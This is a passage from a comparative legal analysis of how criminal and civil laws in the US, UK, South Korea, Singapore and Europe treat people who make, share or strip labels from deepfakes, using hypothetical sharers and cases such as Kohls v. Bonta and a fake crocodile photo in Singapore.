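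Supporters of these offences can argue that viewers create a market. In one Gyeonggi investigation, three teenage sellers had 24 paying customers. That argument is stronger for punishing buyers than for punishing someone who watches a free clip once. The offences also face constitutional objections in some countries. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish a person merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession of child pornography, partly because shrinking the market would help protect the children shown in the material. An American law against possessing sexual deepfakes of adults would probably need a similar argument about victims. Florida's law is easier to defend because it applies only to people who intend to promote the image maliciously.

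The hardest cases involve viewers who know that a video is synthetic but not whether the person shown agreed to it. The Korean offence covers only images made or distributed against that person's will, so a viewer's sincere belief that the person agreed should protect him. If he only has doubts, a court would need evidence that he had some specific warning, as with recklessness about unlabelled posts. A title that names a private individual or a channel that advertises fakes of classmates would be such a warning.

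## Sharing false election, emergency and news content

Dev's belief that the video is real can decide the case if it shows a candidate confessing to fraud or a mayor ordering an evacuation, because sharing a genuine recording of either event would be lawful. His guilt therefore depends largely on what he knew about the fakery. The same belief would help him little if the video were sexual.

Someone who shares a video of a candidate confessing to fraud may know that software produced it and still believe that the candidate committed the fraud. That belief is a poor defence under a law against election deepfakes, because the sharer knows the recording is fabricated. Under a general offence of spreading false information, the sharer could argue that the accusation of fraud is true. A prosecutor would answer that the video also conveys that the candidate confessed, which the sharer knew was false.

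### Four election laws

The Texas and Minnesota offences apply to anyone who meets their conditions, as do Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act and Singapore's Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024. These laws differ in what they require of someone who only shares a video.

| Law | Conduct | Awareness of the fakery | Purpose and period | Maximum prison term |
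|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Making a deepfake video and causing its publication | Intent to deceive when making it | To injure a candidate or influence the result, within 30 days of an election | 1 year |
| Minnesota | Disseminating a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person shown | Knowledge or reckless disregard | To injure a candidate or influence the result, within 90 days before a party's nominating convention or once absentee voting has started | 90 days; 5 years for some repeat offenders |
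| South Korea | Making, editing, distributing, showing or posting AI-made media that is hard to tell from reality | None stated; general rules on intention apply | For election campaigning, in the 90 days before polling day | 7 years |
| Singapore | Publishing online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something he did not | A careful mistake is a defence | From the writ that starts the election to the close of polling | 1 year |

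The Texas offence does not cover people who only share a video. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* applies only to a person who creates the video "and" causes its publication, so Chloe and Dev are not guilty. Ben is probably not guilty, unless a court decides that he created a new video by cropping out the label. Ana did create a video, but her label suggests she did not intend to deceive anyone. If Ana and Ben had planned the deception together, the Texas rules on accomplices could make each responsible for what the other did. González's *H.B. No. 401*, a bill for the 2025 session, proposed removing the 30-day limit but kept both requirements.

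Minnesota's offence does cover sharers. Under the current text, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, it applies if the person "knows or acts with reckless disregard about whether" the item is a deepfake. The 2023 version also covered anyone who "reasonably should know", which is a negligence standard. The legislature replaced those words in 2024, according to the copy of the amendment in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. Dev could have been guilty under the old wording for missing a glaring flaw, but under the current wording he is not guilty if it never occurred to him that the item might be fake.

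South Korea bans realistic AI-made campaign material in the 90 days before an election, even if it is labeled and whether it helps or harms the candidate. Before then, campaigners may use such material if they label it. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the 90 days began on 5 March. The ban does not contain the word "knowingly", but the general rules that protect unknowing viewers of sexual deepfakes also apply to it. Dev therefore lacks the required intention, while Chloe may have a Korean version of dolus eventualis.

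Both could also argue that they were not campaigning. Korean election law does not treat simply expressing an opinion as campaigning, and in 2018 the Supreme Court held that sharing someone else's Facebook post without adding a comment does not by itself show an aim to get a candidate elected or defeated. A repost with a caption urging people not to vote for the candidate would be harder to defend.

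Singapore's law covers reposting as well as original publication, and it too applies to favourable fakes. Its conditions concern the content rather than the sharer's state of mind. Dev could still rely on the Penal Code's general defence if a good-faith mistake of fact led him to believe that the law justified what he was doing. Good faith requires due care and attention, so the defence would fail if he had ignored an obvious warning.

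In the United Kingdom, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result. The rule predates deepfakes, but a fabricated confession to fraud would probably fall within it. The accused escapes liability if he shows that he believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for doing so, which means that, as in Singapore, sincerity alone would not protect Dev.

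### Actual malice

The phrase "reckless disregard" in the Minnesota statute comes from American defamation law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that misdescribed several events in Montgomery, Alabama, including police actions. A jury awarded $500,000 to L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner responsible for the police. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, whether or not the defendant acted out of spite.

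The newspaper was like a sharer because other people had written the advertisement. Its staff could have found the errors by checking the paper's own news files, but the Court considered the failure to check negligence at most. Later decisions extended the rule to candidates and to criminal libel. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court explained that a failure to investigate is not enough to show reckless disregard, which requires evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the truth.

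Dev had no doubts, so he did not act with actual malice, however gullible he was. Chloe thought the comments calling the video fake might well be right, and a jury could treat that as serious doubt. The test depends on what she thought rather than on how likely the video actually was to be fake. The fact that such comments are often wrong would therefore not help her much, unless she knew this and had dismissed them for that reason.

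Requiring actual malice satisfies the constitutional standard for defamation of public officials, but it may not allow a state to punish other kinds of political falsehood. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, even though the defendant knew his claim was false. The justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning, and two thought a narrower law might survive, but they agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

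### How California's law fell

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a video in which an AI-generated imitation of then-Vice President Kamala Harris said things she had never said. Elon Musk shared the video, Governor Gavin Newsom called Musk's post misleading, and California soon enacted AB 2839. The statute prohibited distributing "materially deceptive" election content with malice, which it defined as knowing the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth.

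In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the federal district court in eastern California held the whole statute unconstitutional and granted a permanent injunction against its enforcement. Because the statute regulated speech according to its content, California had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Judge John Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, citing the robocalls that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in 2024. He found that the statute failed the second requirement for several reasons:

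- It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
- It covered content that was merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, whereas defamation and fraud require more.
- It let any recipient sue for damages, even against someone who had only republished the content.
- California had not shown that existing civil claims, fact-checks and user-written notes on posts would fail.

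California argued that the falsehoods it targeted were meant to deceive voters. Mendez replied that under *Alvarez* intent to deceive is not enough, so the demanding mental state requirement did not make the statute constitutional. He suggested that California could instead target lies about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually interferes with voting. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm. These alternatives would do little about a fake confession released two days before a vote, since a defamation case would take far longer.

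The statute exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer saying the content had been manipulated, and in many videos text of the required size would have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found that people had mistaken the plaintiffs' parodies for authentic recordings, so the definition could cover jokes that their authors never meant anyone to believe. He held the statute unconstitutionally vague as well.

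Earlier that month, Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He based that ruling on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

### The Minnesota cases

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. Their case involves a chain of sharing much like the one from Ana to Dev. Kohls had labelled his Harris video as a parody and disclosed that he had digitally generated or edited parts of it. Musk shared it on X without mentioning either fact, and Franson reshared Musk's post without adding a warning.

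In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, held that Kohls could not challenge the state's deepfake statute, because a video labelled as parody is not realistic enough to count as a deepfake. Franson could challenge it, because a reasonable person might believe the unlabelled copy. The state argued that nobody would take the video for a real recording, but there was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had considered it realistic. The same video can therefore be lawful when its maker posts it with a parody label and potentially criminal when someone else posts it without one. The court did not decide whether Franson had the mental state the crime requires.

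The court also did not decide whether the statute is constitutional. It upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction because Franson, who had voted for the law in 2023, waited more than 16 months before asking for one. The judges wrote that the 2024 amendments changed only the timing and penalties, but the amendments also replaced the negligence standard, which makes the current offence easier to defend than the version the judges quoted.

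Musk's company, X, brought its own challenge. In July 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino paused its constitutional claims until the *Kohls* appeal was over but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). She rejected that claim in December. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) reports that X had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that entitled it to sue. Mental state was part of the reason, as the judge thought X unlikely to spread deepfakes with reckless disregard, although its users could still face charges, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* notes that the ruling did not address the First Amendment claim.

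The Eighth Circuit has since refused to rehear *Kohls*, and the district court is holding the case for possible coordination with X's lawsuit, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Minnesota's offence therefore remains in force.

Minnesota can distinguish its statute from California's because Minnesota's has no disclaimer rule for satire, covers fakes that help a candidate as well as those that hurt one, and lets only officials, the person shown and affected candidates seek a court order. But it also allows prison sentences, and a convicted candidate forfeits the nomination or office. The state will also need better evidence that fact-checks and replies are inadequate. The district court excluded the state's expert declaration on that point because the declaration cited an article that ChatGPT had made up.

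Earlier rulings do not favour Minnesota. Its previous law on false campaign claims, *Sec. 211B.06* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2023), also required knowledge or reckless disregard, but in 2014 the Eighth Circuit held it unconstitutional as applied to claims about ballot questions. In August, the Eighth Circuit (2026) held that the state cannot criminalise the speech of a group of Minnesotans who want to express their belief that certain felons cannot vote. Both cases concerned statements in words. Minnesota could argue that a counterfeit recording is different because it attributes to a real person words they never said, which makes it closer to impersonation than to argument.

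### Offences that cover any false message

The false communications offence in section 179 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has a much higher threshold. It applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to a person who sends a message containing information they know to be false, intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and has no reasonable excuse. The sender need not have created the content, so reposting can be an offence. Recognised news publishers are exempt. The maximum sentence in England and Wales is six months in prison.

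Chloe would not be guilty, because suspicion is not knowledge, and Dev clearly would not be. Even Ben might not be guilty. In the false emergency, he knows that the order to flee is fake, but he expects it only to embarrass the town hall. The prosecution would have to prove that he meant to frighten people. An English court may infer intention if he realised that serious fear was virtually certain, which is plausible for a message telling residents that a chemical leak is heading towards them. In the election variant, damage to a candidate's chances is not physical or psychological harm, so Ben would have to intend something more, such as distress to the candidate.

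Section 7 of Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) prohibits communicating a false statement of fact if the person knows or has reason to believe both that it is false and that communicating it is likely to have an effect listed in the section, such as harming public safety, influencing an election or reducing public confidence in the government. The statement can be an image or a sound. An individual faces up to five years in prison.

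"Reason to believe" falls between knowledge and ordinary negligence. The Penal Code defines it as having sufficient cause to believe something. Under that definition, Singapore's courts ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts that the accused actually knew. A sharer cannot avoid liability by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, but does not have to look for further facts. If Chloe had read only comments saying "AI!", she might well have lacked sufficient cause to believe that the video was fake. A comment linking to the original footage would probably have given her that cause.

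Prosecutors use the section. In March 2026, the Singapore Police Force announced that a man who had posted videos online would face three counts under it, alongside defamation and other charges (*Man to be charged with offences under the Penal Code and POFMA*, 2026).

### The crocodile at Pandan Reservoir

Singapore prosecutors charged Ye Lin, a 30-year-old landscaper who worked for a contractor of PUB, the national water agency, with a simpler offence. On 20 August 2026, he photographed Pandan Reservoir, used an AI tool to add a crocodile, and told a colleague he had seen the animal. His supervisor forwarded the picture to PUB, according to the Times of Suriname's *Man krijgt vijf weken cel in Singapore vanwege AI-foto van krokodil*. The authorities suspended water activities for two days and hired a specialist to track the crocodile.

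Ye Lin used the AI tool a second time to persuade his supervisor that the picture was real. He admitted it was fake only after a PUB employee found screenshots of his AI chat on his phone. Tan (2026), in *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir*, reports that prosecutors charged him with transmitting a false message and with obstructing justice by deleting the image and the record of his use of Google's Gemini. The first offence carries up to three years in prison and the second up to seven.

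He pleaded guilty to transmitting an image that he knew to be false, and on 3 December 2026 the court sentenced him to five weeks in jail, taking the obstruction charge into account (Chua, 2026, *5 weeks' jail for man who used AI to create fake image*). The court heard that he had made the picture for his own amusement and had not expected so much trouble. He could still be convicted because the offence requires knowledge that the message is false but no intention to cause harm. Under section 179 of the UK Act, the same explanation could have led to an acquittal.

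While the police were still investigating, the home affairs minister described the law more narrowly. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting* (2026), he told Parliament that people may be liable if they give false information to the authorities or knowingly circulate it "with the intention to cause alarm". Someone who read only that answer might think the law did not cover pranks.

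The supervisor was in Dev's position. He passed on a fake that he apparently believed and set off the official response, but he lacked the knowledge that the false message offence requires. It would also be hard to call him careless. PUB's AI checks on the picture were inconclusive, according to Chua's newspaper. An employee who sees what looks like a crocodile in a reservoir where people row and canoe should report it promptly, even if he is unsure.

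### Chloe and Dev in the election and the emergency

The results below apply if the election video circulates within the period each law covers and both sharers want to damage the candidate. Chloe has read comments that call the video fake without linking to evidence, while Dev has seen no warning.

| Rule | Video | Chloe suspects it is fake | Dev believes it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas election offence | Election | Not guilty | Not guilty |
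| Minnesota election offence | Election | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| South Korea's 90-day ban | Election | Possibly guilty, if she was campaigning | Not guilty |
| Singapore's 2024 election law | Election | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| UK section 106 | Election | Probably guilty | Not guilty if he shows reasonable grounds |
| UK section 179 | Emergency | Not guilty | Not guilty |
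| Singapore's false message offence | Emergency | Not guilty unless wilfully blind | Not guilty |
| POFMA section 7 | Either | Uncertain | Probably not guilty |

If Chloe reposts the confession because she finds it funny and has no interest in who wins the election, she lacks the intent required for the Minnesota offence, even if she is almost certain that the video is fake. Dev meets the intent requirement because he wants to end the candidate's career, but he believes the video is real.

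His best defence under section 106 is that the video was convincing, because people often fail to recognise a well-made fake. The defence is weaker if he knew the account was notorious for hoaxes or if he had already read a detailed fact-check.

In the emergency, people can also die while Chloe waits to check the video, so having doubts does not settle whether she should share it. If she reposts the mayor's order with the words "unconfirmed, check the town's website", she warns her neighbours without vouching for the video. The caption proves that she had doubts, but it also makes it very hard to argue that she meant to deceive or frighten anyone. If she writes "confirmed, leave now" instead, she claims knowledge she does not have, and a prosecutor could use the caption as evidence that she was indifferent to the truth.

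## Civil claims against makers and sharers

People who sue over a deepfake usually want money, the removal of every copy, or both. Some courts can order even a blameless person to remove a copy, but damages normally depend on what the defendant knew or should have known. English defamation law is the main exception, because a sharer who honestly believed a false accusation may still have to pay damages for repeating it.

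### Repeating an accusation

A statement is defamatory if it damages someone's reputation. English and American courts both apply the republication rule, under which a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if he had made it himself. Crediting the original account is no defence. In England, a sharer who relies on truth must prove that the accusation is true, not just that someone else made it. The caption "unconfirmed" could help Chloe in the false emergency, but it would help her little if she reposted the candidate's confession.

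In *Cassidy v Daily Mirror* (1929), a man told a press photographer that he was engaged to the woman beside him, and the newspaper printed their picture with the news. He already had a wife, who sued because her acquaintances would conclude that she had only pretended to be married. She won, although the newspaper could not have told from the picture that the story was false. Dev is in a similar position because he passes on a convincing picture with a false story attached.

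Pictures can be defamatory, but how viewers understand them depends on what surrounds them. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a tabloid printed photographs of two soap opera actors' faces on the bodies of near-naked models in pornographic poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had created the pictures without the actors' permission. The House of Lords rejected the libel claim because an ordinary reader would have read the explanation too. A clear label could therefore defeat a libel claim over Ana's copy, but it would not help Ben, who cropped the label out.

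For statements published since 1 January 2014, claimants in England and Wales must also show that the publication caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. This protects many small sharers. If Dev has 30 followers and all of them had already seen the election video, the candidate would struggle to show that Dev's repost met this test.

### The defence for innocent distributors

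Section 1 of the UK's Defamation Act 1996 protects a defendant who proves three things:

1. He was not the author, editor or publisher of the statement.
2. He took reasonable care in relation to its publication.
3. He did not know, and had no reason to believe, that he was contributing to the publication of a defamatory statement.

Parliament had printers, booksellers, live broadcasters and internet providers in mind. Dev did not originate the video, and he is not a "publisher", which here means a commercial publisher. But "editor" includes anyone with editorial or equivalent responsibility for the decision to publish, and Dev decided to repost the video.

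Even if a court overlooked that, he would probably fail the third condition for the election video. The condition refers to a "defamatory" statement rather than a false one, and Dev knows that a confession to fraud will damage the candidate's reputation, even though he thinks the candidate deserves it.

The section 1 defence suits a sharer who cannot tell that a post is defamatory. Suppose Dev reposts a synthetic picture of a man dining with a woman, and only the man's friends know that she isn't his wife. Dev has no reason to think that the picture harms anyone's reputation. When judges assess his care, they must consider the previous conduct or character of the author, so reposting from a known hoax account would count against him. He could also lose the defence by ignoring a complaint. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet* (1999), an internet provider left a forged message online after the man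 whose name was on it asked for its removal, and the court held that the provider could no longer rely on the defence.

For the election video, Dev has a better chance with a separate defence for statements on matters of public interest. Dev would have to show a reasonable belief that publishing the video was in the public interest, which is hard to do without having checked anything.

### Fault in American defamation claims

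American law gives sharers more protection. The candidate would have to prove actual malice, but other people in the same video might not. If it also showed the candidate's driver collecting an envelope of cash, the driver would sue as a private person. The leading case on private plaintiffs is *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a police officer. A magazine published by the far-right John Birch Society falsely called Gertz a Leninist and accused him of joining a plot against the police. Its managing editor had not tried to check the charges.

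The Supreme Court held that states may choose their own standard for private plaintiffs, provided that they do not impose liability without fault. Most states have chosen negligence. The Court also held that a plaintiff who does not prove actual malice can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost income. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), it relaxed that limit for statements on purely private matters.

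Dev was probably not negligent towards the driver if the fake was well made, because even people looking for such fakes often miss them. Chloe had read warnings, so a jury could reasonably find that she should have checked. But Section 230 blocks many of these claims against people who only repost.

### Federal claims over intimate images

A truthful image cannot support a defamation claim, and a fake that looks like a stolen private recording may not suggest anything discreditable about the woman in it. Congress therefore created a separate claim in 15 U.S.C. 6851, in force since October 2022. It lets a person sue someone who disclosed an intimate image of her knowing that she had not consented or recklessly disregarding whether she had. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000. Whether the statute covers deepfakes is uncertain, because it refers to a person "whose body appears"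 in the image, and the body in a deepfake may belong to someone else or to nobody.

The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would settle that question by adding claims for "intimate digital forgeries". The person shown could sue anyone who knowingly did any of the following without her consent:

- made or possessed the forgery with intent to disclose it
- disclosed it
- solicited and received it
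- made it, even without intending to disclose it, if the maker knew or recklessly disregarded that this harmed her or was reasonably likely to

In every case, the defendant must have known or recklessly disregarded that the person depicted did not consent. Ben would be liable for asking Ana for the video as well as for posting it. Liability for making a deepfake without sharing it resembles the Korean awards for deepfakes that nobody had released.

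The fixed damages would remain $150,000, rising to $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The person shown could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. To establish those profits, she would need to prove only his gross revenue, and he would have to prove his expenses. The court could add punitive damages. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the violation.

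Dev might argue that he did not "knowingly" disclose a forgery because he thought the video was real. That argument is weaker here than under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The bill defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", and its claim for disclosing such depictions requires only that the defendant knew the person had not consented or was reckless about it. Dev believed that the video had leaked, so he had no reason to think the woman had consented. He could reply that the bill repeatedly lists depictions and forgeries as alternatives, which suggests they are separate categories. But his reading would excuse a man who believed he was spreading a stolen recording of a real woman, so a court would probably reject it.

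The DEFIANCE Act is not yet law. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks legislators' positions. Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026). The 2024 version of the bill lapsed on 3 January 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Senate passed Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-consensual Edits Act of 2025*. The current version will also lapse if it is not enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* treats the weeks before the House's December break as the last chance to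 pass it.

### Likeness rights in Tennessee and the NO FAKES bill

Other American laws protect a person's likeness whether or not the content is sexual. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public "with knowledge" that the person did not authorise its use. The defendant need not know that software produced it. Dev could be liable for the sexual video because he thinks it leaked, which implies that the person did not authorise its release. For the election video, he could rely on the Act's protection for news and comment.

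The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone in the country a property right in their voice and visual likeness. As introduced in May, it requires more knowledge than the Tennessee statute. An individual would be liable only if he actually knows, or wilfully avoids knowing, that the material is a digital replica that the person shown did not authorise. Dev would not be liable because he does not know that it is a replica. Chloe only suspects it, so she would not be liable either unless she took steps to avoid finding out.

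The bill also excludes individuals who remove the material as soon as feasible after learning what it is. Labelling a replica is not a defence, but genuine news, commentary and parody are exempt unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. An individual who violates the right owes the greater of $5,000 per work or the actual damages plus their profits. Because the bill preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025, it would leave the ELVIS Act in place.

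The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes an amendment limiting liability when a deepfake happens to resemble someone who isn't famous, and reports that several senators from both parties still had concerns, mostly about free speech. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate with a replacement text on 24 June, according to the cover page of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4591* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to advance it on the floor on 30 September, but Ted Cruz blocked her, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill can still pass, but its supporters must now find time for the ordinary procedure before it lapses in January.

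### Likeness, privacy and data protection in Europe

The Danish government's 2025 proposal to amend the Copyright Act closely resembles NO FAKES. It would let people object when someone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or other personal characteristics without their consent. They would not have to show that the imitation deceived anyone or damaged their reputation. Parody and satire would generally remain lawful. Like the American bill, the proposal concerns public sharing, so it probably would not cover Ana's message to Ben.

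Most European countries already protect likeness through privacy law. In Germany, publishing someone's picture generally requires consent, and a fabricated nude violates the general right of personality. A claim for damages requires intent or negligence. Anyone who reposts what he believes is a stolen sexual recording is at least negligent about the woman's rights, so Dev would owe damages for the sexual video. He would have a much better defence against a candidate's claim over the confession, because he could say that he reasonably took it for news.

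The woman also has a claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since a recognisable picture of her is personal data even if it is false. The regulation exempts what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that an equivalent exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page, because an indefinite number of people could read them. Ben, Chloe and Dev posted publicly, so they cannot rely on the exemption. Ana made the video at home and sent it to one friend, so she can reasonably argue that the exemption covers her. Even if it does, the woman can still sue Ana under national privacy law, which has no such exemption.

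The Court of Justice has held that a person who breaks the GDPR's rules must pay for the resulting damage unless he proves that he was not at fault. Dev would therefore have to explain why he believed the election video, and the candidate would not have to prove that Dev was careless.

### Orders against people who are not at fault

German law separates damages from orders most clearly. Victims can demand that a violation of their rights stop, whatever the violator knew. Dev may have reasonably believed the election video, but once the candidate proves that it is fake, a court can order him to delete it and not to post it again. Even if he owes no damages, he may have to pay for the lawyer's letter that preceded the lawsuit.

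Under the GDPR, a person can likewise demand erasure of unlawfully processed data without proving fault, subject to an exception for free expression. Someone who made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing it about the request. Ben might therefore have to contact the accounts that reposted his copy.

English courts have a narrower power. After a claimant wins a libel case, the judge can order a website operator to remove the statement and people who were not its author, editor or publisher to stop distributing it. Before trial, judges rarely restrain an alleged libel if the defendant says he will prove it true, unless it is plainly false. The candidate may therefore be unable to stop the election video before the vote. The woman in the sexual video has a better chance of stopping hers, because her privacy claim does not depend on whether the video is true.

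The American bills make court orders depend on liability. Under the DEFIANCE bill, a judge could order a defendant to delete a forgery only if the defendant had the required mental state. That limit matters less once a lawsuit or a detailed letter has informed the recipient. Under section 6851, disclosing includes making an image accessible, so a person who leaves the post up after learning that the woman never consented may become liable from then on. The NO FAKES bill protects Dev if he removes the material promptly, which gives him a strong reason to comply without an order.

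A court order usually binds only the people it names, their agents and those who knowingly help them break it. An American order against Ben would therefore not bind a stranger like Dev.

Orders that don't require proof of fault are easiest to justify for the sexual video, because Dev loses nothing he had a right to keep, while the woman suffers for as long as the copy circulates. An order against a political video does more damage if the court is wrong, because it may suppress a genuine recording just when voters need it.

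### Who would owe what

The table assumes that the bills become law as passed by or introduced in the Senate, that Ben knows nobody asked the person shown for consent, and that no exemption applies. It does not cover Section 230.

| Claim | Video | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE bill | Sexual | Liable | Liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Tennessee | Sexual | Probably not liable | Liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
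| NO FAKES bill | Either | Probably not liable | Liable | Not liable unless wilfully blind | Not liable |
| English libel | Election | Uncertain | Liable | Liable if her post caused serious harm | Liable if his post caused serious harm |
| American libel | Election | Uncertain | Liable | Possibly liable | Not liable |
| German damages | Sexual | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| German order to stop | Either | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

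Ana's liability for the later spread of the video depends on whether she could foresee it. If she knew that Ben collected such videos and posted them without labels, a court could hold her responsible for that spread. If he had promised to keep the video private, she might be liable only for the distress she caused by making it and sending it to him.

Ben is the woman's most useful defendant because she can claim from him for much of the damage that Chloe, Dev and thousands of others did by reposting the video. English law holds an original publisher responsible for repetition that he could foresee, and a person who posts a sensational video on a platform with a share button can foresee that others will repost it. Chloe and Dev are generally responsible only for the damage their own posts caused.

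### Dividing the loss among thousands

Suppose the woman loses $200,000 in wages and therapy costs after a million people watch the video, 2,000 of them through Chloe's post. If each sharer paid in proportion to their audience, Chloe would owe 0.2% of the loss, or $400. That would be far too little if one of those 2,000 people was the woman's employer, who dismissed her because of the video. Chloe's post would then have caused all the lost wages. But if the employer had already seen Ben's post, Chloe's may have caused none of them.

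In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a criminal restitution case, the US Supreme Court considered how much one person owes a victim when thousands of others have viewed the same images. Doyle Paroline possessed two images of a woman's abuse as a child, and she sought nearly $3.4 million from him. The majority refused to make him pay for everyone's conduct, but it also rejected the argument that he owed nothing because her losses would have been the same without him. It told judges to base the award on his relative role in causing the losses, considering factors such as whether he had distributed the images. Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 for each such defendant, which spares victims some disputes over how much each one owes.

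Fixed damages also avoid that argument, but they can grow out of proportion to the loss. Under the DEFIANCE bill, 1,000 reckless sharers would owe $150,000 each, or $150 million in total, and the bill sets no cap on the total. Under NO FAKES, 1,000 knowing sharers would owe $5 million in total. The U.S. Constitution forbids statutory damages that are wildly disproportionate to the wrong, so a defendant with a tiny audience could challenge the larger sum. English libel law has a different safeguard. A defendant can't reduce his damages by showing that others spread the same lie, but he can point to damages the claimant has already recovered from them.

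Claimants also have to decide who is worth suing. In 2012, Twitter users wrongly identified the British politician Lord McAlpine as a child abuser, and his lawyers counted about 1,000 tweets and 9,000 retweets. He let users with fewer than 500 followers settle by giving £25 to charity and pursued more prominent ones, including Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons.

### Anonymous and penniless defendants

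A claimant cannot collect damages from someone she cannot find. In *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973), the House of Lords ordered the customs authorities to name importers who were infringing a patent, although the authorities had done nothing wrong. Claimants now use such orders to make platforms identify users. English courts can also issue injunctions against "persons unknown", which help get copies removed even if nobody learns who posted them.

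In the United States, many courts require a plaintiff to produce evidence for her claim before they will unmask an anonymous speaker. The NO FAKES bill would let her skip that step. A court clerk would have to issue a subpoena to the platform if her takedown notice and sworn declaration were in order. This is cheaper for victims, but even a successful subpoena may yield only a disposable email address, and a politician could misuse the process to identify a critic. The bill would also discourage anonymous posters from contesting a removal. According to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, they would have to supply a notarised signature and contact details and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court.

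A victim who identifies the sharer may still not be paid. Many makers and sharers are teenagers or have no savings, and insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate harm. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages has little reason to take such a case, even though both bills would make losing defendants pay the victim's legal fees.

In the United States, the sharer's intent can also determine whether the debt survives bankruptcy. The usual liquidation procedure does not cancel debts for "willful and malicious injury". In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this covers intended injuries but not reckless or negligent ones. If Ben posted the sexual video to humiliate the woman, he would probably still owe her the money after bankruptcy, but Chloe could probably have a debt based on recklessness cancelled.

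## Duties to label, and liability for removing a label

Ben did more than anyone else to make Ana's video deceptive, because he cropped out the label. Under the offences and civil claims above, the cropping is mainly evidence of what he knew. Labelling laws determine whether it is also a wrong in itself, and regulators can enforce them even if a video has harmed nobody. Most of these laws bind companies that build AI tools, run platforms or make advertisements. Of the five regimes compared here, only China's expressly forbids individuals from removing a label.

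### Who has to label under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the businesses or other bodies that offer an AI system under their own name, to build machine-readable provenance signals into the system's output. Deployers, the people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden signals for this, because viewers must be able to notice the label without a special tool.

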